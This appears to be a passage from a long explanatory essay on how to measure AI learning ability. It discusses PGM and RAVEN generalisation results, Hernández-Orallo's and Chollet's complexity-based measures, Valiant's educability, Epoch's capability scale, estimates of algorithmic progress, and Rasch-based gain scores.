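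| Learning task | What is new in the test | WReN | DRNet | Slot Abstractor | PoNG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Only the puzzles themselves | 62.6% | 99.1% | 91.5% | 98.1% |
| Interpolation | Colours and sizes between those in training | 64.4% | 83.8% | 91.6% | 75.2% |
| Held-out triple pairs | Two rules that never appeared together | 41.9% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 97.7% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | Two attributes that never followed rules together | 27.2% | 93.7% | 63.3% | 92.1% |
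| Held-out triples | A new combination of relation, object and attribute | 19.0% | 48.8% | 20.4% | 46.1% |
| Extrapolation | Colours and sizes beyond the range in training | 17.2% | 22.2% | 39.3% | 19.9% |
| Held-out line type | Any rule about the type of line | 14.4% | 27.9% | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| Held-out shape colour | Any rule about the colour of shapes | 12.5% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 12.6% |

The order of difficulty has been fairly stable. The seven later networks that Małkiński and Mańdziuk list have, on average, the same four worst tasks as WReN, in the same order. New combinations of familiar rules have become much easier since 2018, but rules about an attribute that followed no rule in training have not. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, November 2026) still described networks as close to perfect on the neutral version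 and close to chance on extrapolation and the held-out attributes. Slot Abstractor is a partial exception, with 39.3% on extrapolation.

The order of the learners is much less stable. On a single scale of learning ability, the more able learner should do at least as well on every task. DRNet meets this condition against some of the seven networks, but not against Slot Abstractor, which is 17 points ahead of it on extrapolation and 28 points behind on held-out triples. Which of the two learns better depends on the kind of novelty. The scale also has a large gap between the four easiest tasks, where the seven networks average 69% or more, and the rest, where they average 31% or less. Held-out shape colour hardly separates the networks, since even the best gets only 16.9%.

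Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing raw accuracies between the versions. WReN did slightly better on the interpolation puzzles than on the neutral ones, even though it had to handle unfamiliar colours and sizes. The interpolation puzzles use half as many colours and sizes, which makes each puzzle simpler. The drop in accuracy from new puzzles of the kind WReN trained on to the test puzzles is a better measure of how much novelty lowers accuracy. This drop was less than a point in the neutral version, but accuracy fell from 79.0% to 64.4% in interpolation and from 69.3% to 17.2% in extrapolation.

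Extra information during training affected accuracy on some tasks more than others. When Barrett and colleagues also trained WReN to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle, its accuracy on held-out attribute pairs rose from 27.2% to 51.7%. On extrapolation, its accuracy fell slightly, to 15.5%. By Yang and Kunda's definition, the tasks with this added training are new items, because the learner received different experience.

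### A shortcut in RAVEN

RAVEN, the other collection that Yang and Kunda mention, shows how a learning task can be easier than its makers intended. Its puzzles have seven layouts, from a single central object to a large shape around a grid of small ones. Mondal, Webb and Cohen (2023), in *Learning to reason over visual objects*, explain that the wrong answers were generated in a biased way, so a network could get almost every puzzle right by looking only at the eight possible answers.

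For example, suppose a test maker produces every wrong answer by changing one feature of the right one. The right answer then has more in common with the other options than any wrong answer does, so a learner can pick it out without knowing the rule. High accuracy after training would show that the learner had found this pattern, which may be far easier to learn than the rules of the puzzles.

Other researchers replaced the answer choices with an unbiased set and called the result I-RAVEN. Researchers usually check for such shortcuts by training a network that sees only the answer choices. Barrett and colleagues' network of this kind scored 22.4% on PGM's neutral puzzles, so PGM's answer choices also contain clues to the correct one, but these are far too weak to explain the later scores above 90%.

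Removing the shortcut does not make the two collections interchangeable. MLRN, a network that gets 98.0% on PGM's neutral puzzles, scored only 29.8% when Mondal and colleagues trained it on I-RAVEN. They suspect that MLRN's design suits PGM in particular. The smaller training set may also contribute, since I-RAVEN has only 42,000 training puzzles, about a thirtieth of the number in one version of PGM.

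A later variant, A-I-RAVEN, allows a more direct check of Yang and Kunda's claim that greater conceptual distance makes a task harder to learn. In one version, colour stays constant within the training puzzles but changes according to a rule in the test. In another, the same is true of both colour and size, so the test has two new features instead of one. Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained 14 networks on both versions, and all 14 did worse on the second, although the weakest were close to chance on each. PoNG scored 80.3% on the first and 44.7% on the second. PGM offers fewer such comparisons, because nobody can say in advance whether a new line type is further from the training puzzles than a larger size.

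### Difficulty of learning and difficulty of performing

The interpolation puzzles were simpler to solve but required more generalisation. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, separates these two kinds of difficulty by distinguishing between generating a policy and applying it. A *policy* here is any procedure for doing a task. A learner generates a policy when it learns to add from examples, and applies that policy when it works out 234 + 998, which is harder than 3 + 2 because it takes more steps.

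Difficulty of learning is a property of a task with many questions, not of a single question. The divisions 6/3 and 1252/626 both equal 2. A program that always answered 2 would pass a test containing only the second, without being able to divide. This supports Yang and Kunda's choice to use a whole task as the test item.

To measure the difficulty of learning, Hernández-Orallo first sets a tolerance, ε. A policy π is acceptable if its average result is at least 1 − ε, so a pass mark of 80% means ε = 0.2. The simpler of the two measures is the length of the shortest acceptable policy:

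K(task) = the smallest L(π), among all acceptable policies π

L(π) is the length in bits of the program that carries out the policy. K ignores how long that program takes to run. The second measure adds the running time:

Kt(task) = the smallest value of L(π) + log₂ S(π), among all acceptable policies π

S(π) is the average number of computing steps the policy takes per attempt at the task. This difficulty measure is the Kt of the C-test, applied to the policy that solves a task instead of the rule behind a letter series. As in the C-test, each extra unit of difficulty doubles the computation a blind search needs.

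Hernández-Orallo illustrates the role of the tolerance with a test given to dolphins, sea lions, elephants and many other animals. The subject sees two panels of dots and has to choose the one with fewer. In Hernández-Orallo's version, each panel has between 1 and 16 dots of varying sizes. A program could count the dots, or it could pick random points in each panel, check how many land on a dot, and choose the panel that seems less dark. The sampling program is right about 87% of the time with 100 points per panel, 85% with 50, 75% with 10, and 57.5% with one.

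Many animal studies treat 80% as success. Sampling 50 or 100 points is an acceptable policy at that pass mark, but not at 90%. Adding points can never make the method perfect, because a few large dots may cover more of a panel than many small ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the sampling program is 40 bits long and runs for 1,024 steps, and that a counting program is 60 bits long and runs for 4,096 steps. If these are the best policies of their kind, the task has a Kt of 40 + 10 = 50 at a pass mark of 80%, and 60 + 12 = 72 at 95%. The extra 22 units make the search about four million times as long, even though the panels are the same.

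The same definition of difficulty applies to RAVEN, where a program can take a shortcut by choosing among the answers without looking at the grid. If that program reaches the pass mark and is shorter and quicker than one that infers the rules, the shortcut determines the task's difficulty.

The amount of practice allowed affects a task's difficulty as much as the pass mark does. Suppose the correct response is always the same long text, which the learner sees after each attempt. A learner that remembers earlier attempts can pass with the short policy "repeat the text from last time", but one that starts afresh each time needs a policy that contains the text itself. With unlimited attempts, even K becomes a poor measure of difficulty. The short policy "try every program and keep the best" will eventually solve any solvable task, so no solvable task can have a K greater than that policy's length.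 Kt has a similar problem, because the enormous amount of computation in the search becomes negligible when averaged over endless attempts. Hernández-Orallo therefore suggests fixing a finite number of attempts.

Both measures are too hard to calculate to be practical for grading PGM. Neural networks also do not search blindly, since each error in training shows how to adjust the parameters. Testers can instead measure how much training real learners need, though this still requires a training budget and a pass mark, for the same reasons.

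### A worked example

The table shows how many training examples three hypothetical learners need to reach 80% on four learning tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Learner B | 600 | 6,000 | 60,000 | 600,000 |
| Learner C | 600 | 900 | 60,000 | 600,000 |

Learner B needs three times as many examples as learner A on every task. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.1, so A is 1.1 units more able on a logarithmic scale. For both learners, each task takes ten times as many examples as the one before, which makes it 2.3 units harder. Ability and difficulty are again positions on one scale, as in the Rasch model. If B had not yet tried task 4, a tester could predict from A's 200,000 examples that B would need 600,000.

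Learner C is identical to B except that it starts with knowledge useful for task 2. The scale predicts that C will need 6,000 examples for that task, but C needs only 900.

A tester with a fixed budget does not see these numbers, only which learners reach the pass mark. With 1,000 examples per task, all three pass task 1, only C passes task 2, and nobody passes tasks 3 and 4. Counting passes as ability and failures as difficulty, C is the most able learner, A and B are equal, and tasks 3 and 4 are equally hard. With other budgets the results change:

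| Examples allowed per task | Tasks passed by A | Tasks passed by B | Tasks passed by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 30,000 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With 30,000 examples, A leads and task 3 is easier than task 4. But tasks 1 and 2 now look equally easy, because every learner passes both. At the smallest and largest budgets, the test cannot distinguish between the learners.

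For A and B, ten times as many examples has the same effect as making every task 2.3 units easier, so B never overtakes A, however large the budget. The order of A and C can change with the budget because C's head start helps with only one task.

Raising the pass mark has a similar effect if all the learning curves have the same shape. With the curve used earlier for the fast and slow learners, reaching 95% takes 1.86 times as many examples as reaching 80%. Learner A then needs about 37,000 examples for task 3, so it no longer passes on a budget of 30,000. Real learners can have curves with different shapes. A learner that settles on a policy like sampling dots may reach 80% sooner than one that is still working out how to count, but never reach 95%.

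No single budget or pass mark is correct, but the choice matters less if testers publish the number of examples each learner needs, or its whole learning curve, instead of a list of passes. Testers can get a curve from a single run by testing copies of the model saved earlier in training, as BabyLM does, although a training recipe designed for a shorter run might have done better with the same amount of training. Testers also need to decide what to limit. A learner that needs few examples may use more computation on each, so it may lose its advantage if testers limit computation instead of examples.

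### Knowledge that only one learner has

Learner C's head start is a serious problem for the scale, because difficulty is supposed to be the same for every learner, and Task 2 is much harder for a learner that has not met something like it. Real head starts are less obvious. For PGM's extrapolation task, Mondal and colleagues also used images from the neutral version to train the part of their 2023 network that detects objects. That part had therefore seen the test's larger sizes and other colours before the test, though the part that reasons about rules had not. The network still scored only 20.4%, so in this case the extra experience evidently did not remove the difficulty.

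In their 2024 paper, Mondal and colleagues defend such pretraining by arguing that people do not learn to see from scratch for each new puzzle. This is reasonable for a comparison with people, but the choice of pretraining then becomes part of the test. Barrett and colleagues found that experience matters for people too. In their informal trials of PGM, people who had practised such tests could score above 80%, while newcomers often struggled. They decided not to publish a human baseline, because networks and people come to the puzzles with such different preparation.

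One remedy is to give every learner the same prior knowledge. Eren and colleagues compare six networks that all begin with a pretrained component for detecting objects but differ in how they reason about what it finds. In one task, the networks learn to tell whether two symbols are the same. They train on examples that use only five symbols and are then tested on 95 others. Their accuracies range from 59% to 99%, and the gap must come from differences in the rest of each network and its training.

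Testers cannot equalise the knowledge of finished commercial models in this way. They can only choose tasks unlikely to resemble anything in the models' training, and check whether any model does far better on one task than expected from its other results, as C does on task 2.

### Recipes and repeated runs

If the subject is a training procedure, every detail of the procedure counts, including those that researchers often treat as minor. Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained 14 networks on I-RAVEN with one shared recipe and listed the results next to those the networks' developers had reported. CPCNet's score fell from 98.5% to 70.4%, and PrAE's from 77.0% to 19.5%. PoNG, whose developers chose the recipe, got 95.9%. A shared recipe is fairer in one way, but it may suit some designs better than others. It measures a design's learning ability under that recipe, and the designs may rank differently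 if each is trained with its own best recipe.

Chance also affects the result. Mondal and colleagues reported a score of 95.7% for their 2023 network, the best of five training runs, as was customary. Under the shared recipe, the network averaged 51.0% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Part of that drop is due to the recipe, but a learner that varies so much from run to run has no single level of performance, so the share of runs that reach the pass mark is more informative than the best result.

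Repetition takes a lot of computation when every answer requires a training run. Filling in a table of seven learners and eight tasks five times over takes 280 runs. Each run on PGM involves 1.2 million puzzles, and Mondal and colleagues trained just one network on each of three versions because of the computation required. Even 280 runs would give only rough difficulty values, since there would still be only seven different learners. Retraining a large language model on trillions of tokens for each cell of such a table is not feasible.

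Training runs are easier to repeat when the learning tasks are small. Eren and colleagues report averages over ten runs for the five-symbol tasks, and Mondal and colleagues used only 500 or 1,000 training examples for each of 23 visual tasks. For large language models, testers can have the trained model learn something new during the test, as ARC-AGI-3 does with unfamiliar games. This takes much less computation than repeating the training, but it measures the learning ability of the trained model, not of the procedure that produced it.

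### No free lunch

A more basic objection is that learning ability may not exist apart from a particular choice of tasks. Suppose a learning task has four yes-or-no questions, and training reveals the answers to three. For every task in which the fourth answer is yes, there is another with the same training examples in which it is no. A learner cannot tell these two tasks apart, so it gives the same answer in both and is right in only one. Averaged over all possible tasks, every learner therefore gets the fourth question right half the time.

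David Wolpert proved general versions of this result in the 1990s, which became known as the *no-free-lunch theorems*. If all possible tasks count equally, all learners have the same average accuracy on questions outside their training, so a learner that does better than another on some tasks must do worse on others.

Tests of learning are still useful despite the theorems. Most of the tasks the theorems average over have no pattern at all, so a learner cannot use the answers to the training questions to predict the other answers. The tasks people care about are a small and unusual selection, in which patterns in the training questions usually continue in the other questions. Within such a selection, one learner can do better than another on every task, as DRNet does against some of its rivals on PGM.

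The theorems do rule out a scale of learning ability that holds for all possible tasks. Whoever selects the tasks decides which assumptions lead to high scores. A learner that applies a rule about the colour of lines to the colour of shapes would do well on PGM's held-out tasks but badly on a collection where shapes and lines always followed opposite rules, even if the training puzzles were identical. Barrett and colleagues similarly write that there is no single, objective way in which models should generalise.

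Yang and Kunda accept part of this limitation. They do not expect one test to suit all of today's AI systems, and propose that researchers first identify a domain of problems and the fundamentally different learning tasks within it. Tests that combine several domains would come later, when systems are general enough to attempt them. Until then, a ranking on PGM is evidence about how well procedures learn rules for shapes and lines. Finding out which procedure learns a new language fastest requires learning tasks about languages, which may produce a different ranking.

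## Learning ability as skill gained per unit of experience

When testers compare training procedures on PGM, they fix the number of puzzles and then measure accuracy, so the score does not include experience. Some researchers have proposed measures that do include it, much as a car's fuel consumption relates petrol to distance. Chollet makes the most detailed proposal, defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

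### Chollet's formula

For a system that has to reach a pass mark on each task, the formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × s × Σ p(C) × GD/(P + E)]

The average covers a *scope*, the set of tasks that count. The tester gives each task a value, ω, which is zero if nobody cares about the task, and a pass mark, s, the level of skill at which the task counts as solved. (Chollet's own symbol for the pass mark is θ.)

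C is a *curriculum*, one possible course of training. It consists of the situations the system encounters, its responses and the feedback it receives. The same system may be taught well or badly, so the formula sums over all the curricula that bring it to the pass mark, weighting each by its probability, p(C).

The other three quantities are based on Kolmogorov complexity, as is the C-test. Chollet takes the shortest program that reaches the test's pass mark, which can be called the solution, and works out how much of it other things already contain.

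*Priors*, P, are the share of the solution that the untrained system already contains. If the solution is 100 bits long and someone with access to the untrained system would need only 80 more bits to write it down, P is 0.2. Knowledge unrelated to the task hardly raises P, so knowing a lot of French history puts a system at almost no disadvantage when its ability to learn a board game is measured.

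*Experience*, E, is the relevant information in the training data that the system does not yet have, added up step by step and divided by the length of the solution. Noise and material the system has already absorbed add nothing, but information it fails to absorb counts again the next time it appears. Chollet gives the example of a fast learner that absorbs what it needs in ten steps and a slow learner that needs 100 steps of the same material. If both train for 100 steps, the fast learner's experience stops growing after ten, while the slow learner's keeps growing until the end.

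*Generalization difficulty*, GD, is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the untrained system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. With K(x | y) for the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y, it is

GD = K(solution | training solution, untrained system)/K(solution)

Suppose a system has to label numbers as true or false, and its training examples are −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). One of the shortest rules that fits them is "positive numbers are true". This rule fails if the test includes −0.1 and the correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15. Generalization difficulty reflects how much we would have to add to the short rule to get a program that passes the test.

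If the shortest program that solves the training tasks also passes the test, generalization difficulty (GD) is zero and the task adds nothing to the score. Chollet intends this to exclude systems that only fit the simplest curve to their data. He admits that this seems to conflict with Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. He replies that a program prepared for an uncertain future has to contain information that was useless in the past.

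This exclusion means that Chollet's formula gives no credit for some kinds of learning that most people would consider intelligent. The C-test's letter series are designed so that the simplest rules give the right answer. If each series is treated as a task, with the visible letters as its training, its generalization difficulty is about zero, even if the rule is very hard to find. The same would apply to a scientist who discovered a short law behind many measurements.

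### A simplified case

The table applies the formula to four imaginary learners on a single task, using invented numbers. The solution is 100 bits long, and the task's value and pass mark multiply to 1.

| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Chance of passing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 100% | 0.60 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.60 | 100% | 0.14 |
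| Prepared | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 100% | 0.15 |
| Unreliable | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.30 |

The fast learner starts with 20 of the solution's 100 bits and learns the other 80 the first time it sees them. The slow learner has to see each piece of information five times, so its experience totals 400 bits. The prepared learner starts with 80 bits and learns the remaining 20 the first time it sees them. The unreliable learner is like the fast one but reaches the pass mark under only half of the possible curricula.

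These learners have the same skill when they pass, so a test at the end of training could not distinguish the first three. Under the formula, however, the fast learner scores about four times as high as either the slow or the prepared one.

The prepared learner's priors and experience add up to a denominator of 1.0, the same as the fast learner's, so its lower score comes entirely from the numerator. It starts with most of the solution and has little left to generalize. As a result, it scores almost the same as the slow learner, even though it absorbs everything at once and the slow learner needs five repetitions. A single score mixes how well a system learns with how much it had left to learn, and a reader would need the separate columns to tell which was responsible.

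### What a tester has to choose instead

Nobody can fill in these columns for a real system, because that would require exact Kolmogorov complexities and a list of every possible curriculum with its probability. Chollet accepts that fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical, and presents the formula as a target for computable approximations.

A tester can still make a fair comparison by holding some of the quantities fixed. Chollet first requires that all the systems share a scope. In the formula, the scope consists of tasks that the system can learn, so a system that can learn only one task, but very efficiently, might outscore one that learns a thousand tasks at varying speeds. The tester also needs a pass mark that every system can reach, because the experience behind two very different levels of skill is not comparable. Finally, the systems should start with similar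 priors, which the tester should list. The better learner is then the one that needs the least experience, on average, to reach the pass mark.

This is essentially the table of examples needed by learners A, B and C, with learner C disqualified for its head start.

Chollet also wants tasks that neither the system nor its developers know in advance. He advises against tasks for which anyone can generate new training data at will, because developers could then raise a system's skill through unlimited practice. His ARC puzzles fit this advice, but the PGM puzzles do not, because software generates them. Anyone who adopts Yang and Kunda's example therefore has to limit or count the puzzles each learner uses, including any it saw in earlier training.

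### Potential ability

A related idea is *potential ability*, which concerns how likely a machine is to gain an ability it now lacks, and how quickly. In *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013) observe that people usually judge animals, including other people, by what they could become, and they extend this to machines. They treat permanent and temporary potentials separately, which matters for neural networks because training on a second task can destroy skill at the first.

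A machine that is more likely than another to learn a task quickly may be less likely to learn it given more time. Suppose one machine has a 50% chance of learning a task within ten hours and a 60% chance within a thousand, while another has chances of 10% and 95%. The first has more potential over ten hours and the second over a thousand. These probabilities also depend on the environments the machines might encounter, since a good education speeds up development and a bad one can spoil it. Potential is therefore relative to a time limit and a distribution of environments, just as Chollet's measure is relative to a scope and a set of curricula.

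The two measures treat head starts in opposite ways. The prepared learner in the table needs only 20 more bits and would probably pass soonest, so it has high potential despite its low score on Chollet's formula. An employer choosing a system to train would want to know its potential. A researcher choosing between two learning methods would care more about what each achieves without the head start. (Chollet uses "potential" in yet another sense, for the highest skill that a system could reach on a task after the best possible training.)

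Without a time limit, measuring a computer's potential tells us very little about it. A *universal Turing machine* is an idealised computer that can run any program it receives as input, so a teacher who wants it to play chess can give it a chess program. In *Cognitive Development and Potential* (2017), Hernández-Orallo asks whether such a machine could acquire any ability with the right education if speed did not matter, and whether the same is true of people, who can also follow any program step by step. The machine could acquire any ability that a program can produce. Apart from its finite memory, an ordinary laptop with no learning software therefore has as much potential as the most advanced AI system. Measuring potential without a time limit can distinguish both from a pocket calculator, which cannot run new programs, but not from each other.

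In the chess example, the teacher already had the skill and wrote it into the program, much as Sanghi and Dowe did for their IQ-test program. Without such a teacher, the laptop would have to search for a program. If the simplest adequate program is 40 bits long and the laptop can test a million programs a second, the search takes at most about 13 days. At 80 bits, it takes up to 38 billion years. A one-year time limit would distinguish these cases, and would also distinguish the laptop from a learner that used its errors to guide the search.

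*Cognitive Development and Potential* opens with Charles Spearman's remark that, although he had compared general intelligence to energy, there was good reason to compare it instead to power, which is energy divided by time.

### Educability

Taking in a program is one part of *educability*, which *The Parameters of Educability* (Valiant, 2024) defines as the capability to acquire and apply knowledge. Valiant, a computer scientist, thinks researchers have made little use of the concept of intelligence because they never agreed on a behavioural definition, which educability is meant to have. Educability has three parts: learning from examples, learning from explicit instruction, and chaining together things learned at different times to deal with a particular situation. A universal computer has the second part in full, since any program is an explicit instruction, but it cannot learn from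 examples unless someone supplies a program for that too.

Valiant uses the *probably approximately correct* (PAC) model, which he introduced in 1984, to describe learning from examples. A PAC learner must, with high probability, find a rule that is right about most new examples, using a manageable amount of computation. Suppose the learner has 1,000 candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks any rule that fits all its examples. A rule that is wrong at least 10% of the time has at most about a 1 in 20,000 chance of fitting 94 random examples. Even if 999 rules are that bad, the chance that any of them fits all 94 is below 5%. So 94 examples are enough for 95% confidence that the chosen rule is right more than 90% of the time. With a million candidate rules, the same guarantee requires 160 examples. Priors that narrow a million candidates down to a thousand therefore reduce the number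 of examples needed by 66.

The PAC guarantee holds only if the new examples come from the same source as the old ones. It would cover PGM's neutral version but not its extrapolation version. Chollet's generalization difficulty is an attempt to measure the novelty that the PAC model leaves out.

Valiant wrote in 2024 that current AI systems had essentially only the first part of educability. That claim is harder to defend now that agents can store a user's corrections as written rules and apply them to later requests, as in *Learning on the Job*.

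Valiant's main claim is that no single number can measure how well an educable system performs. Anyone who builds or educates such a system has to make many choices, which he calls parameters, including which sources it should trust, how it checks what it hears, which methods of reasoning it learns, how it manages its working memory and how it forms new concepts. Even trust has no best setting. In one set of experiments, two adults give a child different names for an unfamiliar object. Children up to the age of three believe the adult they know better, even if that person has named things wrongly before. By five, they prefer an adult they know less well who has been more accurate.

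Which learner gains more can depend on the environment, which undermines a universal ranking. Suppose a trusting learner accepts all 100 statements it hears, while a sceptical one accepts only the true statements among the 50 it can check. If every statement is true, the trusting learner gains 100 truths and the sceptic 50. If 40% are false, the trusting learner gains 60 truths and 40 falsehoods, while the sceptic gains about 30 truths. If each falsehood does as much harm as a truth does good, the trusting learner's net gain in the second case is 20, compared with the sceptic's 30 or so.

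The argument counts against a score meant to hold in every environment, but it does not rule out a score for a stated mix of environments. A tester who knew that three quarters of teachers were honest could average the results over that mix and rank the two learners. Chollet's scope and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's distribution of environments serve the same purpose as the stated mix. Valiant also allows for comparison within one part of educability, since he credits the PAC model with giving researchers a criterion for comparing learning algorithms.

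### Models and benchmarks on one scale

None of these definitions gives a figure for the language models that people use. A more practical method relates the ability of finished models to the computation used to train them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) first puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. It uses the two-parameter IRT model, with each whole benchmark as an item and the percentage score as the result, and replaces θ with C, the capability of a model. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a discrimination of 4, GPT-4 would score about 12% and GPT-5 about 90%.

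Ho and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch AI, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models that attempted several benchmarks make it possible to place the easiest and hardest ones on a single scale. The researchers set the scale's zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older and fairly easy benchmark.

A single number leaves out some differences between models. Several Claude models did better than predicted at programming and worse at a geography test with pictures, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The number also depends on the choice of benchmarks, since dividing one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

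The capability scale covers finished models, so it has the weakness of any final score. To get from there to the training procedure, Ho and colleagues used this equation:

C = k × ln F + b

F is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, k is the gain in capability from more computation, and b is the quality of the training procedure. If two models are trained with the same amount of computation, the one with the higher b makes better use of it.

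Newer models tend to have both more computation and better procedures, so comparing old and new models cannot separate the two. Ho and colleagues therefore looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, four models of different sizes shared the same algorithms and data, so b should be the same for all four, and k should be measurable from the differences in their capability. The average k was 0.168, so doubling the computation adds about 0.12 units of capability.

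With k known, subtraction gives b for every other model. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving the same gain through computation alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times, as much computation, so the computation needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year in total, so better procedures would account for a little over half of that rise.

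The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because of k. With the value from Llama 2, the improvement is about fourfold a year, and with the value from Llama 3.1 it is about twentyfold. The full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues trusted the Llama 3.1 figure less but had no strong reason to exclude it. They left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones, because F would not include the computation spent on the larger model. Olmo's use of answers from Qwen raises the same problem.

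The equation also assumes that a better procedure saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains why it may not, using the example of a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. In his invented numbers, this design might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a training run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient in one of 10^25. If so, an efficiency figure applies only to a particular amount of computation.

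### Anthropic's account of its own progress

Developers have more direct evidence, because they know how they trained their models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years, according to Kaplan's article as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports.

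"Dominated" suggests a larger share than the roughly one half that Ho and colleagues' figures imply, but it is not a percentage. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the limit of 10^26 operations includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

One training run uses only part of the computation that goes into developing a model. Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments and for generating training data. If a company tries a thousand changes to its training procedure and keeps the best, the final run may look very efficient, but the other 999 trials used computation too.

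Kaplan's figures also show how much a model's score can depend on the later stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had practically the same pretraining loss, 0.279, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 versus 0.902) but also a lower score (137 versus 149). Kaplan attributes such differences to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback on its attempts. This practice is also experience, so a measure that counted only pretraining text would make the later models look like better learners than they were.

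### Better procedures or better lessons

Ho and colleagues count better training data as part of algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of data from the rest. They took publicly known recipes for building models and public collections of text from different years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

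At 10^19 operations, the newer data reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and the newer model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were largely independent, so multiplying them gives about a 44-fold improvement in six years, or a little under twofold a year. This is far below Ho and colleagues' central estimate. One likely reason is that Patel and Han studied only pretraining, whereas many of the models Ho and colleagues analyzed had learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

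Scale may be another reason. The largest runs in this experiment used a ten-millionth of 10^26 operations. Patel and Han think model research contributed mainly by making very large training runs possible, which small runs cannot show. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room for material of mixed quality.

Some of the gain from data may come from training on the test task. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of, while a recent one used a classifier trained to pick out text that improves a model's results. If those results are benchmark scores, selecting text this way is training on the test task as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues define it. Models may learn more in general from the newer text, or they may mainly learn what raises their scores on multiple-choice benchmarks.

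Whether better data make a better learner depends on what is being tested. If the test covers the company's whole procedure, including how it chooses its texts, then choosing better data counts as an improvement in the learner. If it covers only the network and the rule for adjusting its parameters, then in Chollet's terms only the curriculum has improved, just as a pupil can learn more from a clearer textbook without becoming a quicker learner.

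### Computation as one cost of learning

Ho and colleagues measure progress per unit of computation. Chollet instead measures skill per unit of information, but says a tester could add computation to the formula as a separate term, along with time, energy and the risks a system runs while it learns. A procedure can reduce one of these quantities by increasing another. For example, the recipe in *Pre-training under infinite compute* needs less data because it uses more computation.

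Suppose one procedure reads a billion words once, and another reaches the same skill by reading 200 million words 25 times. If the models are the same size, the second procedure uses a fifth of the data but five times the computation, so it gains more skill per word and less per operation. The two measures also disagree for Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B, which gained about the same skill per operation but very different amounts per word.

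Learning ability, defined as skill gained per unit of experience, is closer to Chollet's measure than to skill per operation, because operations measure the computation used in learning rather than the experience. For a model of fixed size, however, the number of operations rises in proportion to the number of words it processes in training, so part of an apparent reduction in computation may be a reduction in experience. A single efficiency figure cannot distinguish the two, but a developer can make the difference clear by publishing the amount of text, the number of passes over it and the computation separately.

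Whether it matters more to save data or computation depends on which is scarcer. A company that has most of the internet to train on but too few chips will prefer the procedure that needs fewer operations. A hospital that wants a model to recognise a rare disease from 200 cases will prefer the procedure that needs fewer examples, because it can buy more computation but cannot buy more cases.

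## Measuring change in ability over time

To measure skill gained per unit of experience, a tester must measure both the gain and the experience. The simplest measure of the gain is the subject's score after training minus the score before it. When the scores are percentages, this difference depends on how hard the items were and where the subject started.

### Percentage points and Rasch units

Suppose Anna's score rises from 50% to 70% and Ben's from 90% to 99%, on items that all have the same difficulty. Anna gains 20 percentage points and Ben gains 9. But Ben gains more on the Rasch scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds of success. Anna's odds rise from 1:1 to 7:3, a gain of 0.85 units on that scale, while Ben's rise from 9:1 to 99:1, a gain of 2.40.

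On items 2.2 units easier, the same change in ability would have raised Anna's score only from 90% to 95.5%. A tester who knows the difficulty of the items can work out that her 20-point gain on the original test and a 5.5-point gain on the easier one reflect the same change.

The Rasch scale does not settle who learned more, however. Equal steps on it multiply the odds of success by equal factors, but they need not be equal amounts of learning. A tester could replace every ability θ with e^θ and every difficulty b with e^b, because the Rasch formula can also take this form:

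P(correct) = e^θ/(e^θ + e^b)

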